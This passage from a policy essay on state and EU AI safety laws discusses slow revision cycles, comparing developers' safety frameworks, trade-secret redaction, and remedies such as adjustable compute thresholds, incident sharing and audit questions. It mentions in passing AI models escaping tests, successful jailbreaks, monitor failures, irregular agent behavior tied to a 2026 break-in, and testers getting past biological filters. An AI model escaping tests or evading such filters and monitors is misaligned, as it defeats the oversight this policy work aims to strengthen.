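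Illinois's revision step will also be slow. The framework and audit duties in the Illinois General Assembly's text begin in January 2028, and the first report with recommendations is due a year later. If a flaw became obvious in February 2028, the agency might recommend a fix in January 2029. If legislators passed it that summer and it took effect in January 2030, the flaw would have lasted almost two years after it became obvious.

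In Europe, signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and under the AI Act the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code "as appropriate". The office also receives unredacted frameworks and samples of test results, so it has most of what it needs to compare developers. But there is no public comparison, so developers can't learn from a rival's better method, and neither can legislators elsewhere.

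In the Carnegie Endowment's study of implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues write that California's experience can provide real-world evidence for federal policy. Without a comparison step, that experience will mostly provide descriptions of what each company did.

### Whether the approach suits AI

About a dozen developers have frameworks, and only around five train the most capable models, which seems too few for useful comparisons. Norway also had few companies, but its leak study worked because it compared events instead, and 33 were enough to show that the training courses had missed the main cause. AI developers could similarly pool records of escapes from tests, successful jailbreaks and monitor failures. These records could show why particular safeguards fail, though not which framework best prevents a catastrophe.

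Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. All three states let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, but developers must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a detailed account of how a filter works could help someone get past it. Illinois offers a reasonable compromise by letting auditors see unredacted material, though the developer may require them to read it on its premises and limit the notes they take. A regulator could review material from several companies under similar restrictions, compare them, and publish the lessons without the confidential details.

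Revising laws through experience works least well where one mistake could be catastrophic. Regulators can't wait for the catastrophe to learn from it, so they need to find smaller events that reliably predict it. BP's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries before its explosion, and investigators concluded that this rate had misled the company about the danger. A fall in minor AI incidents could mislead regulators in the same way.

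Past experience may not apply to new conditions. Sabel and colleagues note that the Gulf of Mexico had 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 with the high temperature and pressure of the Macondo well, which blew out in 2010. One blowout is a rate of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41, depending on which wells one counts. Developers have released many AI models without a catastrophe, but that record is weak evidence that the first model with a dangerous new ability will be safe. For such releases, a government needs a minimum rule that applies before the next round of review.

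Legislatures also tend to turn to other subjects after passing a law, as happened with OSHA's chemical standard. They haven't done so with AI yet. California's legislature took up outside testing again within a year of passing SB 53. But AI gets unusual attention because it is in the news every week, and a law should not depend on that attention lasting.

### Remedies for rules that age

The most direct remedy is to let an agency change a threshold. SB 53 already lists sensible criteria for the department's advice, such as whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature could give an agency the power to decide and require it to follow the same criteria. However, the European Commission can already change its compute threshold and had not done so by September 2026. The law should therefore also require the agency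 to decide by a fixed date each year and give its reasons if it leaves the threshold unchanged. The EPA's repeated reversals on chemical safety show the opposite danger, that a new administration will use the power to undo the rule. Legislators can reduce this danger by letting the agency adjust which developers the law covers but not remove the basic duties.

An expiry date would force legislators to return to the subject. Putting one on a whole law is risky, since opponents could end every duty just by blocking renewal. Letting a single number expire, with its replacement specified in advance, is safer. For example, California's threshold could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations after three years unless the legislature chose a better measure. This would act as a small penalty default: large developers would want the legislature to decide, because otherwise more of their models would come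 under the law. The revenue test would spare startups most of the cost.

Sharing incident data would probably bring the quickest benefit. American nuclear plants must report potentially dangerous events to their regulator, which then warns every other operator about the hazard. The state AI laws provide for collecting reports, but their clauses on sharing them mention legislators, governors and other government bodies, not other developers. OpenAI noticed irregularities in its agents' behavior in May 2026 and disclosed the break-in in July. An early warning to other developers might have led Anthropic to search its own records sooner.

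Companies and their staff also need a reason to report failures that nobody else would notice. Since 1997, American airline employees have been able to report their own departures from procedure under a promise of lenient treatment. A committee representing the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on what to fix, and the FAA decides if the members can't agree. A similar program for AI could cover near misses while keeping full penalties for developers that conceal them.

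None of the four sets of rules provides for outside comparison of frameworks. METR and Stelling et al. have shown that a small team can compare a dozen frameworks, but they could score only what companies had written. A state agency could go further by asking every auditor the same few questions, such as how long outside testers needed to get past the biological filters and what the company changed afterwards. New York could probably require this by regulation, while Illinois might need an amendment. If the agency published the answers each year, legislators could see when a safeguard had become good enough and common enough to require of everyone.
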